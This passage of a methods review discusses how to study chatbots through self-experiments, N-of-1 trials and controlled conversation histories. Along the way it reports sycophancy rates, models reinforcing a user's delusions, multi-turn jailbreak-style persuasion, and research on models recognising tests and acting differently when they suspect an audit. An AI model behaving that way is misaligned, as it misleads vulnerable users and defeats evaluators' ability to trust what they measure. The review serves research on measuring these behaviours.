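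His 35 diary entries are more useful than the counts because they show the tool changing when he spoke, what he said and how a friend heard him. The model was good at explaining his research, and once, when he had no reception on the subway, he waited until the next station to answer a new acquaintance so that he could use it. Another time, he accepted a phrase he had not planned to say, about analyzing themes. A friend said that since he had switched apps, they constantly wondered whether the words came from him or from the AI.

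Some entries also concern what the model had learned. When he began a story about his family, it filled in accurate details he had mentioned only once or twice in the training data. It brought up his religious background while he was introducing himself to someone in an academic setting. Other entries are weaker evidence of learning. When he typed "knish is", the model continued with "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes", and he recognized his own manner in "basically" and "stuff". Ordinary GPT-4.1-mini might have written much the same, and the researchers did not report testing it. In another entry he was impressed by "doradito", an Argentine word for golden-brown that he would have used himself. The word was not in his training data, so it must have come from the original model.

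### Adding measurements

Diaries record some changes poorly, so a few researchers have also worn sensors. In *CGM-Led Multimodal Tracking with Chatbot Support* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the first author wore a glucose monitor for six weeks and discussed the readings with a custom chatbot. The conversations totalled 782 turns, and the chatbot started a conversation 21 times when it detected something abnormal. The researchers defined in advance what would count as a notable event and kept a record of the data and reflections. A second researcher independently coded about 20% of the text, and the team recorded disagreements instead of forcing a consensus.

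Over the six weeks, Pan's body mass index fell from 33.8 to 30.6 and average sleep rose from 5.5 to 6.7 hours. Pan and colleagues rightly warn against treating these changes as causal evidence. The study began after a panic attack and an emergency hospital admission, when a doctor had told Pan to change habits, so both measures might well have improved without a chatbot.

The paper's reasoning about a single lunch is less careful. After 150 grams of purple sweet potato, Pan's glucose jumped from 5.5 to 9.8 millimoles per liter, and the chatbot suggested an unusual sensitivity to its starches. Pan then ate half as much, together with eggs or nuts, and the peak stayed below 7.8. The paper treats this as confirmation, but Pan had changed both the portion and the accompanying food, and either change could have lowered the peak in someone with no special sensitivity. The sensors provide good evidence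 about Pan's body, and the diary gives a believable account of how reassuring the chatbot was during a bad night before a deadline, but neither shows what the chatbot itself achieved.

Adding a second person helps in a different way, by showing how much two people's use of a chatbot can differ. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), two PhD students spent 22 days wearing watches that detected signs of stress. They logged almost the same number of events, 48 and 50, but one asked a chatbot for help with 16 of them and the other with 6. Either diary alone would have given a misleading idea of how often a stressed student wants help from a chatbot. The first student's chatbot gave one short instruction on the spot, while the second student had longer conversations, mostly at the end of the day. Neupane and colleagues suggest that people want help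 in the moment and that by evening the stress has often passed. That is plausible, but the students also used different chatbots and may have had different temperaments.

The study mainly describes experience. The second student felt that the chatbot "did not really know who I am" and would have given anybody similar answers. That may be true, but the student had no one else's answers to compare with their own.

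### Self-experiments as a source of ideas

These studies may suggest what to test even if they prove little. Seth Roberts, a psychologist at Berkeley, made this argument about self-experimentation after spending twelve years experimenting on his own sleep, mood and weight. In *Self-experimentation as a source of new ideas* (2004), he observed that scientists have many methods for testing ideas but few for collecting data that will suggest new ones.

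Roberts's work on breakfast is an example. He often woke at about four in the morning, still tired, and for years nothing he tried had helped. Then a student told him that eating watery food had shortened his own sleep, so Roberts replaced his morning oatmeal with fruit. He slept as long as before but woke early on 9 of 11 days, compared with 8 of the previous 21. He returned to oatmeal for four days and woke early once, then ate fruit for four days and woke early every time. Next he tried eating nothing before 11 a.m., and the early waking almost disappeared. It came back when he ate a piece of fruit each morning for six weeks, and became rare again when he stopped.

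Roberts thought this way of searching worked well because he could easily try things that would be hard to arrange with even one other participant. He also noticed effects he had not been looking for, as when he began watching faces on television in the morning to improve his sleep and found that it affected his mood the next day. In years of records he found slow changes, such as a 40-minute drop in his daily sleep that he had missed until he drew a graph. Roberts (2010), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of my self-experimentation*, adds that most data help a little and a tiny fraction help a lot, so researchers benefit from a method that lets them collect data often.

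David Booth objected, in a commentary published with the 2004 article, that trading anecdotes does not advance understanding until someone tests a hypothesis from the literature in a controlled, double-blind experiment. *Self-tracking the microbiome* lists the standard complaints about self-research, including the placebo effect, the lack of blinding and the experimenter's personal involvement. A post on a statistics blog, *Self-experimentation, placebo testing, and the great Linus Pauling conspiracy* (2009), raises the possibility that Roberts hoped for certain effects and then found them, though it adds that they often work for other people.

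Roberts replied that expectations could not have produced his discoveries, because they had started as accidents. He conceded that expectations could still affect the tests that followed, but said he had believed in many earlier remedies for his early waking and they had failed. He also described a pasta diet on which he lost about 1.5 kilograms and expected to lose more, but regained all the weight.

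This is a reasonable defense against wishful thinking, especially for something as easy to measure as weight, but it does not rule out coincidence. A person who tries many changes and tracks many parts of their life will sometimes see two things change together by chance. Roberts switched his breakfast back and forth, which made coincidence an unlikely explanation for his early waking. He ran no such test of his claim that standing and morning light had kept him free of colds for more than five years.

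He thought self-experiments could find an unlikely idea and make it plausible, after which conventional research could take over. By that standard, the self-censorship that Weinberg noticed is a promising idea, particularly because it worked against a project that needed natural speech. The broad themes of his diary deserve less weight because the researchers were interested in agency, identity and privacy, asked about all three in the survey he filled in, and then sorted his entries into those themes.

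### From one case to others

Autoethnographers answer the objection that one person is not a sample by distinguishing two kinds of generalization. Statistical generalization uses a sample to estimate how common something is in a population, while analytic generalization uses a case to develop a concept that may help explain other cases. In *The interpreter as developer*, the interpreter claims only the analytic kind. He proposes that a professional's unspoken knowledge becomes a usable design when a generic tool fails, and leaves others to test whether this is true elsewhere. He does not estimate how many interpreters could build their own software with a language model.

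A single case can show that something is possible. When Weinberg went back to his notes app, he showed that a person may hide things from a model that will learn from them. Studying a thousand more people would show how often that happens. One case can also refute a general rule, as *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* argues in defense of its own single participant. Xiao reasons similarly when she says that long use of a chatbot does not inevitably lead to magical thinking. Her case does show this, but it does not refute the weaker claim that long conversations tend to become mystical, or that they do so for vulnerable people.

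The answer is much weaker when the concept is an explanation. If ChatGPT became more grounded because OpenAI changed the model, then calibration doesn't explain even Xiao's own conversations, and there is no explanation to apply to anyone else's. Distinguishing between two kinds of generalization doesn't address this doubt, because a sceptic who raises it isn't asking for a larger sample.

Frequencies also matter when researchers give advice. Weinberg and colleagues say they do not claim to generalize to other users of speech devices, yet they recommend how to design such devices. One concern is who can see the model's suggestions. Weinberg shows people his screen as he types, so they sometimes take the model's words for his. Someone who keeps the screen private and uses a synthetic voice would hardly have this problem. How much effort designers should spend on it depends on how many users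 show their screens as Weinberg does.

It can also be hard to tell which features of a case matter. Weinberg was building the model that would learn from him, and he thought about it as he typed. People who use ChatGPT with its memory switched on might censor themselves in the same way, or they might forget that it is storing anything. His case is a good reason to investigate this, but researchers would need to study those users to find out.

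All of this assumes that the researcher has described the original case correctly, and the interpreter took precautions that help with this. His tool shows him terms, names and numbers on a screen while he translates speech at conferences. To document how he built it, he kept 101 exchanges with the language model that planned the work and 122 timestamped instructions to the one that wrote the code. He reports the failures, such as an early version that cut the speaker's sentences at fixed time intervals and mistranslated the pieces. He does not claim that the tool improved his interpreting or reduced his mental effort, because he measured neither.

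He also used the records to check one of his impressions. During a three-hour interview about dark matter, he stopped worrying about missing a term because he felt sure it would appear on the screen within seconds. Two weeks later, he replayed the broadcast with the same software settings and checked 194 occurrences of technical terms by ear. The software caught 57% of them. He cautions that a replay does not exactly reproduce what he saw on the day, but the result suggests that he felt safer than the tool's reliability justified.

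Logs are less useful for deciding which events to study. The interpreter usually remembered a failure first and then looked for it in the logs, so he could easily have missed failures he had forgotten. He closely analyzed only failures that came from the demands of his profession, leaving out ordinary software trouble. He acknowledges that this choice partly explains why professional demands appear so regularly in his account. He proposes testing whether the tool helps by comparing the same interpreter's work at similar events with and without it.

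## Turning one user's history into a controlled experiment

The interpreter's proposed test, comparing his own work at similar events with and without the tool, is an N-of-1 study, in which a researcher puts a single case through two or more conditions in turn and compares the results. Doctors developed the rules for these studies with patients, and most of the rules also apply to a chatbot that has months of one person's history. Researchers can also copy a conversation exactly and test each condition on a separate copy, which prevents one condition from affecting the next, a problem doctors can only reduce.

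### Trials on a single patient

Doctors routinely prescribe a drug and see whether the patient gets better. But many patients get better anyway, and both patient and doctor hope the drug will work. Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues (1986) argued in *Determining Optimal Therapy* that this method is very prone to bias and proposed randomized trials in individual patients.

*The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) describes the case that prompted the idea. A man with poorly controlled asthma was taking several drugs, including theophylline. The investigators alternated theophylline with a placebo while he kept a diary of his symptoms. After two rounds, he ended the trial early because the difference was obvious to him. He turned out to have been much worse on theophylline. He stopped taking it, and his asthma stayed under better control on a lower dose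 of steroids.

The vocabulary for such trials comes from the reporting guideline *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues, 2015). A period is the time a patient spends on one treatment, and a pair is one period on each treatment. Investigators usually randomize the order within each pair so that nobody can predict which treatment comes next. Blinding keeps the patient and the doctor from knowing the current treatment. In one insomnia trial, the placebo contained 3% valerian so that it would smell like the real capsules.

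Carryover occurs when the effect of one treatment persists into the next period. Investigators often leave a gap, called a washout, to let the first drug wear off. A period effect is a change that would have happened without treatment, such as hay fever easing as summer ends. A review of 100 reports of medical N-of-1 trials found that 91% did not say whether the investigators had checked for carryover, and 97% did not mention period effects.

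*A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients* (Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues, 1988) recommends the design for chronic, stable conditions and for drugs that start and stop working quickly. If a drug cures the patient in the first period, there is nothing left to compare in the second.

### Switching memory on and off

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ChatGPT's memory of her makes it side with her more often. She writes 20 probes, each describing a quarrel in which outside readers agree that the narrator is at fault. She picks eight pairs of days, with memory on for one day of each pair and off for the other. Each day, software submits each probe to ChatGPT in a new chat. The day's score is the number of answers that side with her.

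| Part of the trial | With a patient | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Some days or weeks on the drug or the placebo | A day with memory on or off |
| Random order | A pharmacist draws the order within each pair | A coin toss decides which day has memory on |
| Blinding | Patient and doctor cannot tell the capsules apart | The person scoring the answers does not know the day's setting |
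| Washout | A gap while the drug leaves the body | New chats, and no trace of earlier test questions |

Eight coin tosses can come out in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. If memory has no effect on the answers, each day would have produced the same score whichever way the coin had landed. The researcher can therefore run a randomization test, recalculating her result for all 256 possible sequences to see how unusual the actual result is.

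If ChatGPT sides with her more often with memory on in all eight pairs, none of the other 255 possible orders gives a total as high. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable to her hypothesis if memory has no effect, is therefore 1/256, or about 0.004. If she would have been just as interested in the opposite result, she should double the p-value.

The test can also account for the size of each difference. Suppose the eight differences are 3, 1, 4, 2, 2, 5, 1 and 3 answers. If one of the pairs with a difference of 1 had gone the other way, 3 of the 256 orders would give a total at least as high as hers, and the p-value would be only 0.012. If the pair with a difference of 5 had gone the other way, 31 orders would reach her total, and the p-value would be 0.12. In both cases, seven of the eight pairs support her hypothesis, but only the first is good evidence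 for it.

Even the perfect result applies only to this user, this version of the model and these 20 probes. Another user could run the same trial and find, with an equally small p-value, that memory makes ChatGPT less inclined to side with him. The 320 answers also amount to fewer than 320 separate pieces of evidence, because the researcher tossed the coin only eight times and, as Shamseer and colleagues warn, repeated observations of one patient are not independent.

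The number of pairs also limits what a trial can show. The asthma patient completed only two pairs, which have four possible orders, so a randomization test could not have given a p-value below 1/4. His lasting improvement after he stopped theophylline was important extra evidence. He also ended the trial when the answer looked clear, and anyone who does this will sometimes stop on results that look clear only by chance. The researcher should set the number of pairs, or a stopping rule, before she starts.

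Keeping the researcher blinded is hard because an answer that mentions her dog by name reveals that memory was on. She could ask someone to remove such details before she scores the answers, but an answer built around her circumstances might make little sense without them.

Washout is even harder than in a drug trial. A drug eventually leaves the body, but Jarin and colleagues found that information stored by ChatGPT can outlast the deletion of chats and memories. The trial also adds to the memory it is testing. By the eighth day with memory on, ChatGPT may have stored that she keeps asking about the same 20 quarrels. She could write a fresh set of probes for each pair, but its stored information would still show that she writes a lot about quarrels. If some of her information remains available when memory is off, the two conditions will be more alike than she thinks, and the trial will underestimate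 the effect of memory.

### Copying the history

A researcher can avoid carryover between probes by sending the conversation through an API, where she controls the text the model receives. She saves the conversation, adds a probe and records the answer. Then she returns to the saved copy, which contains neither the first probe nor its answer, and adds the next probe. She therefore needs no washout period, the wait a doctor uses to let one drug wear off before giving a patient the next.

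Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used this method to study what makes models wrongly agree with users. They wrote 3,298 probes, each a single message containing a claim, and decided beforehand whether each claim deserved agreement. In each condition, a model read a fixed text, then one probe, and wrote one answer. The researchers did not adjust the probe to suit the text before it.

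In the same study, the 14 models, when given no personal information, agreed inappropriately in 14.0% of probes where the user sounded very open to disagreement and in 34.2% of those where the user did not. That 20-point gap is nearly three times the largest average effect of personal information in the study. Someone who asks a test question in the natural course of a long chat may sound more certain in month six than in month one. The answers could then become more agreeable even if the model didn't use the earlier conversation.

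Much smaller changes in wording can matter too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Keeping the wording fixed makes a comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that wording, so each probe is worth writing in several versions.

A model can give different answers to identical inputs, because models usually choose words partly at random. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four chatbots each of 1,000 prompts three times, each time in a new conversation. They scored the answers for three kinds of sycophancy, and all three answers received the same score in only 76% of cases. A researcher who collects only one answer per condition could easily mistake this variation for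 an effect of the user's history.

Some self-experimenters use fixed questions but do not branch. In Northwoods Sentinel's *Three Wheels and a Governor*, a blogger who sells a kit for introducing oneself to AI models asked Claude a fixed set of questions, loaded one of his essays, and asked again. He repeated this until Claude had read three essays, which he reports were enough to stop it sounding generic. By the third round, Claude had more text than in the first, different text, and probably its own earlier answers in context, so he cannot tell which made the difference. He could start a new copy of Claude for each number of essays and randomly choose which essays it received. That would remove the earlier answers and the fixed order, but a copy with three essays would still have more text than a copy with one.

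### Four arms

To separate the length of a history from its content, a researcher needs more than two conditions. The study of "Lee" had this problem, since his longer history was also the more disturbed one. A simple illustration uses four arms, with the same probes after each:

- None: the model receives only the probe.
- Unrelated: the probe follows a long conversation that reveals nothing about any user, such as a series of mathematics questions.
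- Other: the probe follows an equally long conversation with a different person.
- Own: the probe follows an equally long conversation with the researcher.

If each name stands for the average score in that arm, the total effect of the researcher's history divides into three parts:

own − none = (unrelated − none) + (other − unrelated) + (own − other)

Comparing a model's responses given the user's own history with its responses given no history measures three effects added together. The first is the effect of having a long text before the probe. The second is the effect of having a person in that text, with opinions, feelings and a way of talking. The third is personal fit, the effect of the history belonging to the user who is asking. A researcher who makes only this comparison can't separate the three, so she might conclude that the model has learned to please her when it would behave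 the same way after months of talking to someone else.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something close to this, using invented users and conversations of 32,000 tokens. Compared with no history, a conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 percentage points. Conversations with a user raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the probe was written for a different user. Including a user therefore made a difference of about 3 to 4 points. Their other figures imply that the matching user's conversation raised agreement by about 1.7 points, the low end of the 1.70 to 2.55 range, so matching the user to the probe seems to have added nothing.

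Short profiles produced a very different pattern. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the probe, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, while a profile of someone else changed little, so almost the whole effect came from the profile matching the user. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A researcher who tested only one of these two models could have called the effect negligible or alarming, depending on the model.

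The profile added 3.87 points instead of 6.97 when 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated it from the probe. A personal description at the start of a very long chat may therefore have less influence than the same description placed next to the question.

The texts in the four arms differ in more ways than their labels indicate. A conversation about mathematics is dry as well as long, and the dryness may explain why agreement fell. A second kind of unrelated text, such as recipes, would help test that. Results in the "other" arm depend on whose history is used, so one stranger's history is not enough. That history may also contradict the probe, for example if a question about "my wife" follows months of messages from an unmarried teenager. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each probe for a particular user, so a matching profile may give the model information relevant to the question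 as well as information about who is asking it.

### Doubling a profile

Changing one variable sometimes unavoidably changes others. PersistBench, a 2026 test, gives a model a profile of saved memories and then asks questions designed to bring out sycophancy. It also tests an instruction telling the model to use memories only when they are directly relevant and not to treat the user's remembered beliefs as facts. An informal follow-up tested whether this instruction works differently when the profile is twice as long.

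The experimenter doubled the profile by writing one new memory for every existing one, rejecting any that repeated or contradicted the rest of the profile or seemed likely to cause sycophancy. GPT-5.2 then answered 200 sycophancy questions under four setups, using the original or doubled profile, each with or without the instruction. Another model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored the answers.

With the original profiles, the instruction reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 58% to 41.5%, a drop of 16.5 points. With the doubled profiles, the rate fell from 50% to 31.5%, a drop of 18.5 points. The second drop was 2 points larger, with a 97.5% range from −7.5 to +12, so the instruction could work noticeably better with the doubled profiles, noticeably worse, or equally well. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many questions.

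The other problem, which more questions would not fix, is that doubling the profile changed more than the number of memories. It also added new content, and because the new memories came first, the original ones stayed next to the question but moved further from the beginning. Without the instruction, sycophancy fell by 8 points when the profile doubled, which could be due to the larger number of memories, the content of the new ones, or their position.

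The experimenter showed Kimi the doubled profile for every answer it scored, to keep the scoring materials the same across conditions. But GPT-5.2 had produced half the answers without the added memories, so Kimi may have marked some of those answers as ignoring or misusing information GPT-5.2 had not been given.

Adding memories to a profile changes both their number and their content. To separate the two effects, a researcher could write ten different sets of additions and place them at random points in the profile. An effect that appeared with nearly all the sets would probably come from the number of memories, while one that appeared with only two or three would more likely come from the content of those sets.

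### What changes in a live product

In an app, the company can replace the model without telling anyone, which creates a period effect. An update between two pairs of days in the memory trial does little harm, because both days in each pair still use the same model, but an update in the middle of a pair distorts that pair. A researcher who spends three months with memory off and the next three with it on lacks the protection of pairing days, as did Xiao, whose three threads involved a succession of models.

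Updates can change a model's behavior drastically, as they did with ChatGPT-5, the API model that reversed its behavior in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. In August 2025, its harmful behavior outweighed protective behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, by about ten to one. In October, protective behavior was ahead by a similar margin. The API name had stayed the same because it refers to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT is using. API users can often choose a version with a date in its name, which is safer for a long study, but users of an ordinary app can't.

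ChatGPT keeps rewriting its summary of the user, so the "memory on" condition may also change between the first day of a trial and the last. Saving the visible summary before each period would record only part of the change. She cannot copy an account that holds three years of her history, so the closest substitute is to open several new accounts and give them all the same history, as Morosini and colleagues did with their personas on X.

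Turning memory off doesn't make the app equivalent to the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* describes a comparison in which researchers turned off chat history and memory, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial, and prepared the same prompt in every session before submitting all of them within seconds of one another. The API versions were still 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts, or changing the randomness and reasoning settings, did not reliably close the gap.

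The researchers could only match each app to the API model that seemed closest, so some of the gap may come from different versions of a model. They also could not rule out hidden routing, in which a company sends some requests to a different model without telling the user. Running the "none" arm through an API and the "own" arm in a personal account therefore changes the channel as well as the history.

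For sycophancy, whether a model is used through its app or its API can matter more than the user's history. Klem and Peters used Reddit posts by people judged to be at fault, as Cheng and colleagues had, along with pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides. They counted answers that validated the writer, softened criticism, accepted the writer's framing, or sided with the writer in both versions of a conflict. Across all four measures, the rate was higher in the app than through the API for ChatGPT (82% against 64%), Claude (64% against 45%) and Gemini (57% against 47%). DeepSeek's rate was lower in the app (61% against 68%). Its largest difference was in siding with the writer in both versions, which it did in 82% of cases through the API and 43% in the app.

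*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports the opposite for GPT-4o, which did worse through the API, though not mainly because of flattery. Its average score for overt praise was 1.98 per turn through the API and 1.66 in the app. Klem and Peters point out that the study reports no significance test for this difference, and the published standard errors suggest it could easily be due to chance. Chance is much harder to accept as an explanation for the difference in reinforcing delusions, which scored 6.59 through the API and 3.57 in the app. GPT-4o also referred users to outside help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

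The difference for ChatGPT-5 is smaller and in the opposite direction (2.26 for harmful behavior in the app against 1.95 through the API), and it is also well within the margin of error. DeepSeek is much better evidence that the direction varies between models, since Klem and Peters tested it on 1,000 pairs of posts and found the same result in each of three runs of the app.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* lists possible causes of differences between the app and the API, including different instructions, tools, safety filters and extra training. OpenAI had also said that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a newer or slower-reasoning model, and the researchers found no sign that the API did the same. A conversation like Lee's might trigger such a switch, so an API test could measure a different model from the one a distressed app user would be talking to.

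A researcher can send copies of her history through an API to learn which part of it changes the answers, and use randomized pairs of days in the app to learn whether memory changes the answers in the product she uses. If the effect appears only in the API, the app's instructions may be suppressing it, or the app may never have stored the relevant part of her history in memory.

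## How the researcher's expectations reach the model and the ratings

A researcher can still convey what she hopes to find even if she randomizes the order of conditions and copies a conversation exactly. Psychologists encountered this problem with human volunteers long before chatbots. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, looked for a task that people would refuse or soon abandon when they were not hypnotized. He reports in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) that he could not find one.

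In one pilot Orne describes, the experimenter gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, took away the volunteer's watch, and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They tended to continue for hours, and afterwards they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. The groups had only three or four people each, and Orne calls the work highly informal.

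Willing volunteers are a problem because they want the study to succeed. Orne's volunteers often asked him at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" He argued that volunteers try to work out an experiment's purpose and then behave in ways that support the hypothesis, mostly without realizing it. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the hypothesis, including rumors about the research, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researcher expects a change.

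Orne then showed that such cues could produce results by themselves. Other researchers had reported that sensory deprivation caused odd mental effects. Orne left volunteers alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they were not deprived of much. One group had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. The other group had no button and was told they were only controls. Of 14 measures, 13 differed in the direction Orne had predicted, and 6 of them were significant at a lenient 10% level. Other laboratories could have kept replicating the original deprivation studies, because they would have copied the panic button with the rest of the procedure.

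### Two compliant subjects

A chatbot may be even more compliant than Orne's volunteers. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Lin notes that this can reward agreement regardless of the question. Some models endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A cue in the text can change a model's answer even if the model has no wish for the study to succeed. Lin compares models to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary movements.

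In a researcher-as-subject design, the human may go along with the hypothesis more than the model does. Orne worried about volunteers who guess the hypothesis, but a researcher who is also the user already knows it, wants the study to work, and writes half of the conversation.

In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, Orne (1969) distinguishes demand characteristics from experimenter expectancy, which he calls experimenter bias. Expectancy comes from the investigator's hopes and can affect how she treats subjects, which cases she selects, and what she notices, records and calculates. Demand characteristics depend on what the subject perceives. When the researcher types the user's messages, expectancy easily turns into demand characteristics, because her hopes influence the messages the model reads.

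Studies of sycophancy have a further difficulty because they measure compliance itself. If a model sides with someone who is fishing for support, that is a real finding, because ordinary users do this too. The result is an artifact when the model is responding to a cue that only a researcher would give. Xiao's complaint to ChatGPT about flattery falls somewhere in between. Many annoyed users might write the same thing, but someone studying flattery would probably write it sooner and more often.

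### Choosing the next message

Nicholls and colleagues compare the structure of Lee's unscripted conversation with ChatGPT to that of a multi-turn jailbreak, in which someone leads a model in small steps toward something it would normally refuse. Lee, the researcher, chose how to respond to each reply. If ChatGPT questioned the simulation, Lee could accept the point, argue, or drop the subject and return to it ten turns later. If ChatGPT played along, Lee could build on what it had written.

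Suppose a model goes along with a strange claim 30% of the time, and the researcher tries again after each refusal but builds on the first agreement. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting an agreement within ten would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The finished transcript would almost certainly show the model joining in, even though it was more likely to refuse than agree on each attempt. In practice, earlier refusals stay in the conversation and could make later ones more or less likely, but trying again would often still raise the chance of getting an agreement.

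Nothing suggests that the researcher playing Lee set out to do this, and a real person in Lee's state might be just as persistent. The transcript shows that one determined user could bring GPT-5.0 Instant to that point, but it doesn't show how often or how quickly other users would.

Researchers who study their own accounts also decide when to press a point, when to start a new chat and when the story is complete. Someone who expects a model to become more flattering may confide in it more as the months pass, which would give it more material for flattery.

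### What the model takes the text to be

The wording of a message can also affect what situation the model infers. Someone who writes that the reflection in the mirror is an evil being may be frightened, writing a horror story or testing the model, and a good answer would differ in each case. When Grok received such a message with no history, it told the user to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backward. Nicholls and colleagues found that before its most harmful answers, Grok sometimes wrote in its reasoning traces (the notes a model writes before its answer) that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked whether this was so.

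Grok treated the conversation as role-play, which it was, because the user was a researcher playing a part. Its behavior therefore doesn't show how it would respond to someone who is ill. Nicholls and colleagues reply that a person in crisis could trigger the same behavior by describing what they are going through. That is plausible, but it assumes that real messages contain the cues that led Grok to treat the conversation as role-play, and the study couldn't check this because it had no real messages.

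A small change to a prompt can alter the whole situation a model infers. Lin describes an experiment in which researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8 and asked whether a shopper would buy it. The model seemed to infer that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and over part of the range its simulated shoppers became more likely to buy as the price rose. When the researchers explained that they were varying only the price, the results became plausible, but such an explanation also reveals to the model that it is in an experiment.

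In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how telling a model which experiment it is in affects its behavior. Bose reran classic psychology experiments on language models and released 41,904 logged trials. The instructions named the experiment in half the conditions, for example as a replication of Asch's conformity study, and presented the same task as routine work in the other half. Some conditions also replaced the textbook materials with invented ones so that a model could not repeat a memorized result.

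In Asch's study, several people secretly working with the experimenter gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about line lengths, and about a third of real participants went along with them. Bose had five scripted agents give the wrong answer before the model replied. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with no assigned personality.

| Effect | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
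|---|---|---|
| Following the wrong majority, textbook task | 0% | 83.3% |
| Following the wrong majority, invented task | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing, textbook story | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Framing, invented stories | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring, known facts | 0 | 0 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost, both versions | 0 | 0 |

The framing score measures how much more often the model chose a safe option over a gamble when the question described gains instead of losses. The anchoring score is 0 if the model ignores an irrelevant number in the question and about 1 if it returns that number. Sunk cost is the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent.

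Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the instructions named the experiment. Even then, two Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time. In some conforming answers, the model gave the correct line length and then wrote that it was following the group, so it had not misread the task. Anchoring depended on whether the model could already answer the question correctly, and the sunk-cost effect never appeared.

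Bose tested the other four effects only on gpt-oss-120B, so it is unclear how common this pattern is. The name "conformity" in the prompt may also have acted as an instruction to conform. Bose has not yet tried a misleading name, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, which would help separate the two explanations.

If a researcher studies sycophancy from a personal ChatGPT account that she has also used for help with her paper, ChatGPT's memory may include what she is testing. Its answers could then shift toward the result she expects or become conspicuously blunt. In either case, they would not show how the model treats other users.

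### Recognizing a test

Models can often recognize a test without being told. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They chose up to five questions for each model, because questions that worked well for one could do little better than chance for another. They calculated how often the model would rank a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

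How realistic a transcript seemed also depended on which model wrote it. Li and colleagues had six models judge coding conversations written by all six, and every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. The effect remained even when up to nine of the last messages were replaced with text from the judging model. An injected history may therefore look more or less like a test depending on which model wrote it. Lee's history came from a GPT model, and GPT transcripts tended to look more like tests than Claude's did. However, coding sessions may be a poor guide to conversations like his.

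*EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it. As evidence that behavior changes, Bose cites earlier work in which reasoning models refused more when they perceived an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognized the prompt as unreal. A model that suspects a test may therefore appear safer or more dangerous than it is.

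Researchers can search a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scoring guide that counts remarks such as "this feels like a simulated scenario", even when the model hedges. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without a separate reasoning step mention being evaluated less than 1% of the time, though their behavior doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of it.

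### Scoring the answers, and what survives

A researcher's expectations can also affect the results after the conversation ends, when the researcher decides which answers to report and how to score them. In the Lee study, hiding the models' names from the coders was probably an imperfect safeguard, because a coder who had scored a few dozen answers might well recognize the models by their writing. GPT-5.2 wrote much longer answers than the others, with many bulleted lists, and Claude often broke off with some version of "Lee, I need to pause here."

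The coders also knew which probe and how much history preceded each answer. Their high agreement does not rule out bias, because people who share an expectation tend to err in the same direction. Hiding the history from them would have been difficult, since an answer signed "Anima" almost certainly came from a condition with history.

These weaknesses threaten some of the study's findings much more than others. The most secure finding is the division into two safer and three riskier models. All five models received the same words, so if the researcher pushed Lee's story too hard or the transcript looked slightly artificial, this was true for every model. A rater who recognized a model might have scored it a little differently in a few places, but this is unlikely to have closed the gap between the two groups.

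However, the models may have drawn different conclusions from the same text. Grok may have treated Lee as a player in a game while Claude treated him as a patient. The difference the study found in their responses would then be real, but it would come partly from how they interpreted the text. Two of Claude's answers included its reasoning by mistake, which gives some evidence of how it interpreted the text. In one, it considered possible medical causes of Lee's experience. In the other, it examined its own part in making him worse. Both suggest that Claude was treating Lee as a real person, but they are only two answers.

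The large changes within models are also fairly reliable findings. With no history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness, and after 116 turns it called itself "an emergent mind". Coder bias could not plausibly explain that contrast. But the longer history also reads more like a story, so GPT-4o may have become more likely to join in a fiction rather than more likely to mislead a sick man.

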